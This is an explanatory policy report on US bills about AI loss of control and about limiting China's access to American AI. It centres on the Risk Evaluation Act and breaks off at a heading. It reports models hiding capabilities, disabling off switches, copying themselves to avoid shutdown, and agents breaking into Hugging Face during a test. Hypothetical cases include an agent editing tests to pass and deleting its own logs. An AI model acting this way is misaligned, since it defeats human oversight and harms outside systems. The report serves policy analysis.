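# United States bills on AI loss of control and on competition with China, 2024–2026

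## The two threats and the path of a bill through Congress

Since late 2024, members of the United States Congress have proposed two kinds of bills on advanced artificial intelligence. One kind would have the federal government test the most capable systems, largely to find out whether people can keep them under control. The other would keep American chips, software and know-how away from China. A congressional advisory body went further and urged a publicly funded race to build the most powerful AI first.

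Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored a bill of each kind in 2025. In January he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321, the decoupling bill), which would prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities inside China. In September he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, the evaluation bill), which would require developers of the largest systems to join a testing program at the Department of Energy.

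### Terms

Developers build a modern AI model by training it. They run it over an enormous body of text and other data and keep adjusting the numbers inside it, the weights, until its output improves. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

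Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months if they never idled. Hawley and Blumenthal set the threshold of the evaluation bill at 10^26 operations.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Lawmakers like to use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model, but the measure is rough because engineers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, instead used thresholds based on money in their AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. The bill covers a system only if its training cost over $100 million in computing and an operator who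 offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill's revenue test and its exemption for structured testing would probably each have excluded that model.

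In everyday use, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or limits, or escapes oversight or shutdown. The evaluation bill defines the term more broadly, to include some minor departures from what an operator intended.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), the advisory body that called for the race, used a slightly stricter definition in 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Commission meant systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Superintelligence usually means AI more capable than AGI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* defines it as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.

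Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill does not use the term AGI. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, can match or exceed people across *most* domains, and could change its own functions in ways that might get around human control. A system could meet all three conditions and still fall short of AGI as the Commission understands it. The third condition also makes danger part of the definition, which the Commission's wording does not.

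### Two framings of the danger

In the rivalry framing, advanced AI is dangerous mainly because China might lead in it or use it against the United States. A clear official example is a joint report on Chinese AI models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November 2026. It covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. In their foreword, the chairmen compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small and rural American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it then cost taxpayers billions. The report's findings concern American dependence on Chinese models, Chinese state support, and the extraction of capabilities from American models. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". One finding addresses how the models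 behave, but it too is about models of Chinese origin.

In the shared-threat framing, advanced AI endangers people everywhere, whoever builds it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by WPXI, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, without distinguishing between companies by nationality. Hawley and Blumenthal made a similar argument in September 2026, when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the evaluation bill. In a letter reported by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they cited swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked into public websites and concluded that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

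The two framings are more useful for classifying arguments and legal texts than politicians, who do not fit neatly into two camps. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, although his own bill would have the government study that question. He preferred to talk about product liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* contrasts him with his Republican colleagues, most of whom stressed the need to stay competitive with China. About a week later, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. In a post that Solender cites, President Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover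 as a "HOAX" and said China's president would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

Speakers in both framings do what international relations scholars call securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the concept in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An analyst asks who makes the claim, whose survival is supposedly at stake, and whether the audience that matters accepts it. Describing a claim as securitization does not imply that the threat is unreal. The rivalry framing presents a threat to the security of the United States, and the shared-threat framing presents a threat to humanity. Each has led to at least one exceptional proposal: the Commission's "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI, and a clause in the evaluation bill that would have officials prepare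 options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The concept is less useful for analyzing the fines, tests, reports and export licenses that make up much of the bills.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. Some circulate a discussion draft first, as Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the draft combined safety frameworks and independent audits for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI models, meaning that federal law would override them during that time. It later became a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

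When a member introduces a bill, it receives a number (S. in the Senate, H.R. in the House) and is referred to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a vote, and most bills get no further. The evaluation bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2025. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of that committee's subcommittees, joined as a cosponsor. According to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, her support might give the bill enough influence to come up in committee, unless opposition from the AI industry stopped it. Six months later its sponsors were still asking for a vote.

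A bill that clears committee needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control. In September 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, signaled that his chamber would take up no AI measure before a six-week election recess. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, members can prolong debate, and most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to end it. Even after the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centers, amendments and the vote on final passage still lay ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their coming Senate majority at 56 to 44, four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate.

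Both chambers must then pass the same text. If their versions differ, negotiators reconcile them and each chamber votes on the result. (Budget reconciliation is a separate process that lets the Senate pass certain spending, revenue and debt measures by simple majority, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains. A rule on AI testing would not normally qualify.) The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapse, and sponsors have to start again. For bills from 2025 and 2026, the term ends on 3 January 2027.

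Fewer than 300 of the roughly 16,000 bills and joint resolutions introduced in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) became law, or under 2 percent. This count somewhat understates how many bills Congress enacts, because it also passes some by including their text in larger bills.

Lawmakers who attach a measure to a larger bill favor the defense authorization act, the annual law on defense policy. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* calls it "must-pass" and notes that it has passed each year for the last half century. A senator who would vote against a chip rule by itself will seldom vote against the whole act to stop it, and a president cannot veto the rule without vetoing the rest of the act. The rule also doesn't need separate floor time or its own 60 votes.

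The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). That left the two chambers to agree on a common text in the short session after the elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned that disputes over total defense spending and over Iran could still delay the act then.

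A drawback of attaching a measure to the defense act is that a handful of party leaders and committee chairs settle the final text in private. The White House usually lobbies for last changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got the GAIN AI Act removed with White House backing. That measure would have let American companies buy AI chips before any went to China. In December 2026 three bills against chip and equipment sales to China survived the same stage, according to anonymous sources cited by Eastland, but the negotiators had not yet released the text.

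### The Commission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has no part in this procedure. According to the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) page, Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, report every year, and recommend legislation where appropriate. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate each choose three of its twelve members. Its recommendations are not binding, and one becomes law only if a member of Congress writes it into a bill and the bill passes.

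The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress in November 2024, with an AGI program at the top, and 30 in November 2026, ten of which it marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Because the Commission's mandate is to study China, its members will naturally treat AI as a matter of rivalry with China. An American system that escaped its own operators would fall largely outside that mandate.

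### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework of 2023

In September 2023, two years before the evaluation bill, Blumenthal and Hawley announced a one-page framework for AI legislation that covered both concerns. They were then chair and ranking member of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (Inside Privacy, 2023) reported that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts five pillars in the framework: licensing, legal accountability, national security and international competition, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

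The text on Senator Blumenthal's website begins with licensing. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (such as GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses (such as facial recognition) would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit them, and conflict-of-interest rules would guard it against industry capture.

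The third pillar, the China provision, is a single sentence stating that Congress should use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and other technologies to China, Russia, other adversary nations and countries that commit gross human rights violations.

Nothing in the text connects the two pillars. A company's license would not depend on where it sells, and the senators did not argue that licensing would help or hurt the United States against China. Loss of control is not among the harms they list, which are breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights, deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and election interference. The framework is therefore closer to the later evaluation bill in its methods, compulsory participation and testing, than in its concerns. It never became law, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy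 documents, still lists it as a proposal (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). In 2025 Hawley took up the two concerns in separate bills.

### Main texts, November 2024 to December 2026

The newest entries date from early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three legislative texts on frontier AI that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

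| Date | Text | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission's annual report | Recommendation of a government program to reach AGI |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney, Reed and others) | Federal review of frontier models for weapons and cyber dangers |
| 29 January 2025 | Decoupling bill, S. 321 (Hawley) | Ban on advancing AI capabilities in China |
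| 29 September 2025 | Evaluation bill, S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Compulsory federal testing program for advanced AI |
| December 2025 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Passed without the GAIN AI Act |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety frameworks, audits, three-year preemption |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu, Moran) | Federal power to order a slowdown or shutdown |
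| Summer 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with limits on state laws |
| October 2026 | AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Liability for hacking by AI agents |
| 18 November 2026 | The Commission's annual report | 30 recommendations; one chapter on China's AI industry |
| Early December 2026 | SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act, revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation regimes with power to block models, per Hashim and colleagues |
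| Early December 2026 | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | China chip limits, cleared for the fiscal 2027 defense act, per Eastland |

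## Test powerful AI at home: the Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal presented the evaluation bill mainly as a way to find out what the most advanced systems can do. In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley argued that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" and that testing would better inform Congress and the public. Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often with little testing, and wanted a federal body to check models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither senator mentions loss of control in his statement, though a good part of the bill deals with it.

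The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has five sections. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. Developers would open their systems to the Department of Energy, and the department would propose permanent rules within a year. Much of the criticism is about how much regulation the initial testing stage contains.

### Which systems the bill covers

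The bill applies to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers or decimals). Because both count, a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching number formats.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier models but not routine commercial AI. Deseret News (2026), reporting on a later House bill that uses the same figure, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have likely used that much compute, but gives no estimates for individual models. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so outsiders usually have to estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length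 of the run. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. If an outsider's estimate of the weights were too low by a factor of three, the model would actually exceed the threshold.

The Secretary of Energy could settle such cases by requesting training details, but only from a developer the bill already covers. The bill has no separate registration step that would show the department which developers have crossed the threshold.

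The definition of "computing power" adds a complication. It includes resources used to deploy and run models as well as to train them, although the threshold itself concerns training. The bill also leaves open whether to count reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers add after the first long run, and whether a model trained on another model's answers inherits the compute spent on the first. (Deseret News gives the House bill's threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. In the Senate bill it is a total. A computer that fast would finish the whole training run in one second.)

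A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The bill has no minimum revenue and no exemption for small organizations, so a startup that substantially reworked someone else's open-weight model could fall under it. The definition does not mention the developer's nationality. The bill defines an "advanced" system as one that has already been trained, but the developer's obligations begin while a run is still in preparation, so presumably a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations counts.

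The Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, and the evaluation bill provides no fast track, so changing the threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. The Secretary therefore cannot extend the program to small developers, or raise the threshold to exempt a favored company, without Congress's approval.

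It also means that the threshold will become outdated as algorithms improve. Biometric Update notes that some high-risk systems might already fall below it. Suppose that engineers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. After three years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25. After seven years, the program's full life, it would take less than 10^24. The department would still be testing the largest systems, but developers could build the equivalent of a 2025 frontier model without notifying it. Hawley and Blumenthal partly foresaw this problem and would have the department propose ways to keep regulation current as algorithms improve, though Congress would still have to act on the proposal.

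Andrew Caprio, an aide to the Utah Republican who sponsored the House bill, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would in effect test many smaller ones, because smaller models often learn from the answers of large ones. He gave DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example. This is only partly reassuring, because a model trained on another's answers can acquire the other model's skills without its safeguards, so a good test result for the first model does not carry over to the second.

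### What counts as an adverse incident

The program's central task is to measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists six kinds:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the U.S. government will weaponize the system;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
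- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- scheming behavior;
- an attempt at any of the above.

Some of these are easier to test than others. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can test whether a model will help someone disable a power grid. But it cannot test in a laboratory whether the model will erode the labor market, because that depends on how many employers adopt it and what they do with their workers. The fourth item also joins its three harms with "and", so read literally it requires all three at once, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

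The definition of a loss-of-control scenario has seven parts, and a scenario needs to meet only one. The mild cases in the table are hypothetical and show how little some of the parts require.

| Part | What the AI system does | A mild case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A coding assistant edits a file it had orders to leave alone |
| B | Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A customer-service bot discusses a topic on its forbidden list |
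| C | Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization | An agent widens its own file permissions |
| D | Operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended | An agent sent to fix one bug rewrites three other functions |
| E | Pursues goals different from the intended ones | An agent told to make a program work changes the tests so that it passes |
| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent deletes the log of its actions |
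| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably so as to be harmful to humanity | None, since harm is part of the definition |

Only part G mentions harm. Part D is the most loosely worded. Read literally, it makes a loss-of-control scenario of an airline's booking assistant writing a poem when asked, because the assistant has operated beyond its intended scope. The bill also does not define "operators". Part B would class a good deal of ordinary misuse as loss of control. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules (a jailbreak), the model does what the user wants but still deviates from rules its designers set.

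This breadth is less alarming because an incident has no legal consequences under the bill. A developer whose system causes one owes no fine and need not report it or shut the system down. The definition only determines what the department looks for. Its breadth mainly makes the measurements less useful. If a stray poem counts as an incident, the likelihood of one is close to 100 percent for every model, and the figure will not help anyone tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. The department could avoid this by grading incidents by severity, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. The definition would cause a bigger problem if Congress later copied it into a law that penalizes incidents.

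Scheming behavior is a narrower category. It means behavior meant to deceive designers or operators, for instance by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Subverting oversight or shutdown overlaps with part F above. Hiding capabilities makes the program's tests less reliable, because a system that does so will get a better result than it should. Semafor reported in July 2026 that testers had caught models hiding their motives, disabling an off switch and copying themselves to avoid shutdown.

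The bill defines superintelligence separately, using the three conditions described earlier. A system qualifies if it meets them or if someone could "easily" modify it to do so. The definition matters only for the studies and policy options that the department would prepare for Congress, and no prohibition depends on it.

### The duty to take part

Every covered developer would have to participate in the program and give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to carry it out. These could include the system's code, training data and weights, the software used to run it, and detailed information on its training and architecture. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who broke either rule "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation."

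The bill has no approval step and sets no test that a model must pass. A developer that takes part and answers the department's requests may release its system even if testing has not finished or begun. When testing is finished, the department gives the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures it has identified. Releasing the model would not break this law even if the report found that it evades shutdown. Some press accounts wrongly described the bill as a licensing system. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* reported that developers would submit information to the department "for testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update referred to "pre-market approvals". The sponsors' press release is also slightly inaccurate, because it describes developers submitting product information before deployment. Under the bill, they submit it when the Secretary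 requests it, which could be before or after.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation quoted by Reason, calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." This misdescribes the legal text, but the bill does give officials some leverage. A developer that has not met a request is out of compliance and may not deploy. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish making requests and provides no special appeal for a developer that thinks a request is unnecessary. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more data.

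A November 2026 House bill includes the approval step that readers attributed to the Senate bill. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (R-New York) would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review the most powerful models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would thus give the government more power over a release than Hawley and Blumenthal's would, but less room to delay one indefinitely.

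The Senate bill is also unclear about whether "deploy" includes hosted services. The term covers any action by which a developer releases, sells or otherwise provides access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including open-source release. Most people use frontier models through a website or an app while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a company's lawyers could argue that a hosted model never leaves the developer's custody. The sponsors surely meant to include such services, given Blumenthal's complaint about products on the market. It is also unclear how a developer could comply before the program is set up, because the department has up to 90 days to do so and the ban has no separate starting date.

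The fine may be too small to make a large company take part. The minimum for a full year is $365 million. If OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is near $70 billion, as Axios reported from unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), that would be about 0.5 percent of its revenue, or two days' worth. The Axios figure is uncertain, but the fine would still be under 2 percent of the more than $20 billion that Sherwood News reported for 2025 in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

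The minimum penalty of $1 million a day looks too small to hurt a company of OpenAI's size, although Biometric Update judged it high enough to keep even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. The penalty could be higher, since the bill sets no maximum. The bill also does not specify who would set the amount or whether a developer that both refuses to participate and deploys its system would pay twice. A large company would probably worry more about openly selling an illegal product to its customers, some of which are government agencies. But a few weeks of even the minimum penalty could ruin a small developer or a nonprofit.

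### What the Energy Department would do

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It has some qualifications for the job. Biometric Update notes that it has long experience of national security research and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. Its laboratories also work on nuclear weapons, so they have staff with security clearances and places to do classified work.

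The program would offer standardized, classified tests. Red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and would have to try jailbreaks at least as good as those the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations. It would use the results to recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and deal with emergencies.

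Both sponsors promised better information for the public, but the bill does not provide for publishing any results. It sends the reports to developers and the plans to Congress. Some secrecy is sensible, since a public description of how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it, but the bill could have required an unclassified summary.

The bill also provides no money, as Patrick Coyle (2025) notes in *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. Testing frontier models takes computing time and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and without an appropriation the department would have to take both from its other work. Under the bill, the department would suggest additional funding in its later plan for permanent oversight, but it would have to run the tests on which that plan depends first.

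Coyle's other practical objection is that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or in response to public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The concern about public requests seems overstated, because that Act already exempts classified information and trade secrets. Theft is a more serious danger. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. If the department collected weights from every leading developer, it would hold the most valuable American models in one place, and the bill sets no standard for storing them and no date for deleting them. The bill allows the department to request weights but doesn't require it to, so the department could avoid much of this risk by testing models on the developers' own servers.

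Coyle accepts that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but he argues that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty is "a de facto regulatory scheme" and is certain to grow into active regulation because the bill does not prohibit it. He has a fair point about disclosure, since a company that must open its code to the government or stop selling its product is regulated in any ordinary sense of the word. His prediction is weaker, because an agency needs authority from Congress to make binding rules, and the absence of a prohibition does not supply it. The bill's only rulemaking power covers the definition of an advanced system, and even there Congress makes the final decision.

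The sponsors do, however, intend the program to lead to more regulation. No later than 360 days after enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. If setting up the program takes the full 90 days, 270 days remain for testing the systems, analyzing the results and writing the plan. The plan would have to:

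- analyze what the tests found about weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the ability to automate AI development;
- recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures;
- outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services;
- propose ways to adapt the rules as algorithms and systems improve;
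- suggest a new office or agency, or more money, if permanent oversight needs them;
- evaluate whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence, threaten economic competition and civil liberties, or endanger humanity's existence, with options for responding.

Licensing and continuous monitoring would go well beyond what the bill itself imposes. A permanent system based on this plan could cover cloud providers and chip owners, who have no duties under the bill unless they are also covered developers. But Congress would first have to pass another law.

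The clause on nationalization, which Biometric Update calls perhaps the most controversial in the bill, asks only for options, among them "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". It does not authorize anyone to seize a company, and Congress could ignore the options. The bill does not say who decides whether superintelligence seems likely, or on what evidence, although the department would presumably judge this from its own tests. It also does not say whether nationalization would mean taking over one project, a company's data centers or the whole industry, which would be very different policies.

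The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause mentions only the program, so on a literal reading the ban on deployment would remain in force after the program ended. A court would probably not enforce a duty to join a program that no longer exists, but one more sentence in the bill would have removed the doubt.

### The Hugging Face incident under the bill

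OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, puts the number of agents in the hundreds. Early reports, including Semafor's, said the agents were looking for the test's answer sheets. But METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models in cooperation with the companies, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

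What would the evaluation bill have done about this incident if it had been law?

The ban on deployment would not have applied to the model under test, because OpenAI had not released it. The agents reached another company's systems, but this was not deployment, because deployment is an action by the developer and OpenAI did not choose to let them out.

The duty to take part would have applied much earlier, because it begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run. A model that is ready for cyberattack tests is well past that point. If the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, which Deseret News considers likely for OpenAI, the company would have had to take part and answer requests for the weights and training details. The department could have tested the model before July, but it would not have had to do so by any particular date. Testing one agent at a time might also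 have missed what hundreds of them did together.

The break-in would easily have counted as a loss-of-control scenario. The agents operated beyond the intended scope (part D) and very probably broke rules that OpenAI had set for the test (part B). Part E, on pursuing different goals, is harder to apply. *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, a New Jersey 101.5 article carrying Associated Press text, notes that researchers have cautioned against calling the system "rogue", since it was working on a goal that humans had given it. This dispute hardly matters for the bill's definition, because parts B and D do not depend on what the agents were trying to achieve.

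Yet the finding would have had no direct consequence. OpenAI would not have owed a fine for the break-in, as long as it was participating in the program. It would not have had to report the incident to the department or to Hugging Face, and no official could have used the bill to order the agents shut down. The lack of a reporting duty is the most surprising omission, because the bill includes a six-part definition of an adverse incident. In a remark quoted by Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said pre-deployment testing "is important, but it is not enough." He had urged lawmakers to combine it with adverse-event reporting.

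Later proposals partly overlap with the Risk Evaluation Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow dangerous models and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A developer that defied the Risk Evaluation Act would reach that amount in 20 days. According to MeriTalk, Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

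The evaluation bill would have been more useful after the attack, for finding out what had gone wrong. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, which he called "reckless", and asked for answers by 1 October. A senator's letter carries no automatic penalty for a slow or vague reply. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could have demanded information about the model's training and design, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for failing to comply, but the answers might have stayed inside the department. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked that companies and the government tell the public more about incidents, capabilities and how well safeguards work.

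The incident also exposes a risk in the testing program itself, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation of their ability to attack computer systems. The Energy Department would have to run adversarial tests on the same class of models, and some of those tests would presumably involve cyberattacks. According to Krishnan, Painter told senators that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to do it. The bill would have the department use its test data to develop containment protocols, but it sets no containment standard for the tests themselves.

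### Cosponsors and the nearest House bill

As of June 2026, the evaluation bill had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had signed on. Neither of the bill's authors sat on the committee, which had to act on the bill first.

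There appears to be no companion, or identical bill, in the House. The most similar House bill is the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican for whom Caprio works. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9965, introduced on 27 July 2026. That was within a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but the bill deals with nuclear risks.

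Much of the design comes from the Senate bill or closely resembles it. The ATOMIC Act would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence *Nuclear* Evaluation Program under the Energy Department, which would run for seven years, with tests at the national laboratories and annual updates to Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Deseret News reports that the act keeps the 10^26 figure and the term "scheming behavior", but only for scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. It also covers other specific incidents, such as helping someone to acquire a nuclear weapon illegally or producing restricted nuclear data. The loss-of-control item concerns control over nuclear weapons, material or facilities, so it would not cover an airline assistant's poem.

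The House sponsors also addressed two objections to the Senate bill by adding protections for trade secrets and proprietary information and by limiting the program to the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs defines these as companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. According to the Deseret News, companies that have spent less would also be covered if they use a large amount of compute for training.

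Jacobs and Maloy's bill also requires less at the end. The department running the program would advise Congress on whether further legislation is warranted, whereas the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have to design a permanent system of oversight. Caprio told Deseret News that the program was a way to get an outside look at what the models can do and "not putting guardrails on it", and he left the discussion of guardrails for later.

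## Cut China off from American AI: the decoupling bill

On 29 January 2025, eight months before the evaluation bill, Hawley introduced a bill to cut China off from American AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had just released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had been a major advance in this technique in September 2024. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) rates R1 as roughly equal to o1. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and claimed to have built it with inferior hardware and a fraction of OpenAI's budget. American technology stocks fell sharply.

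### Hawley's argument

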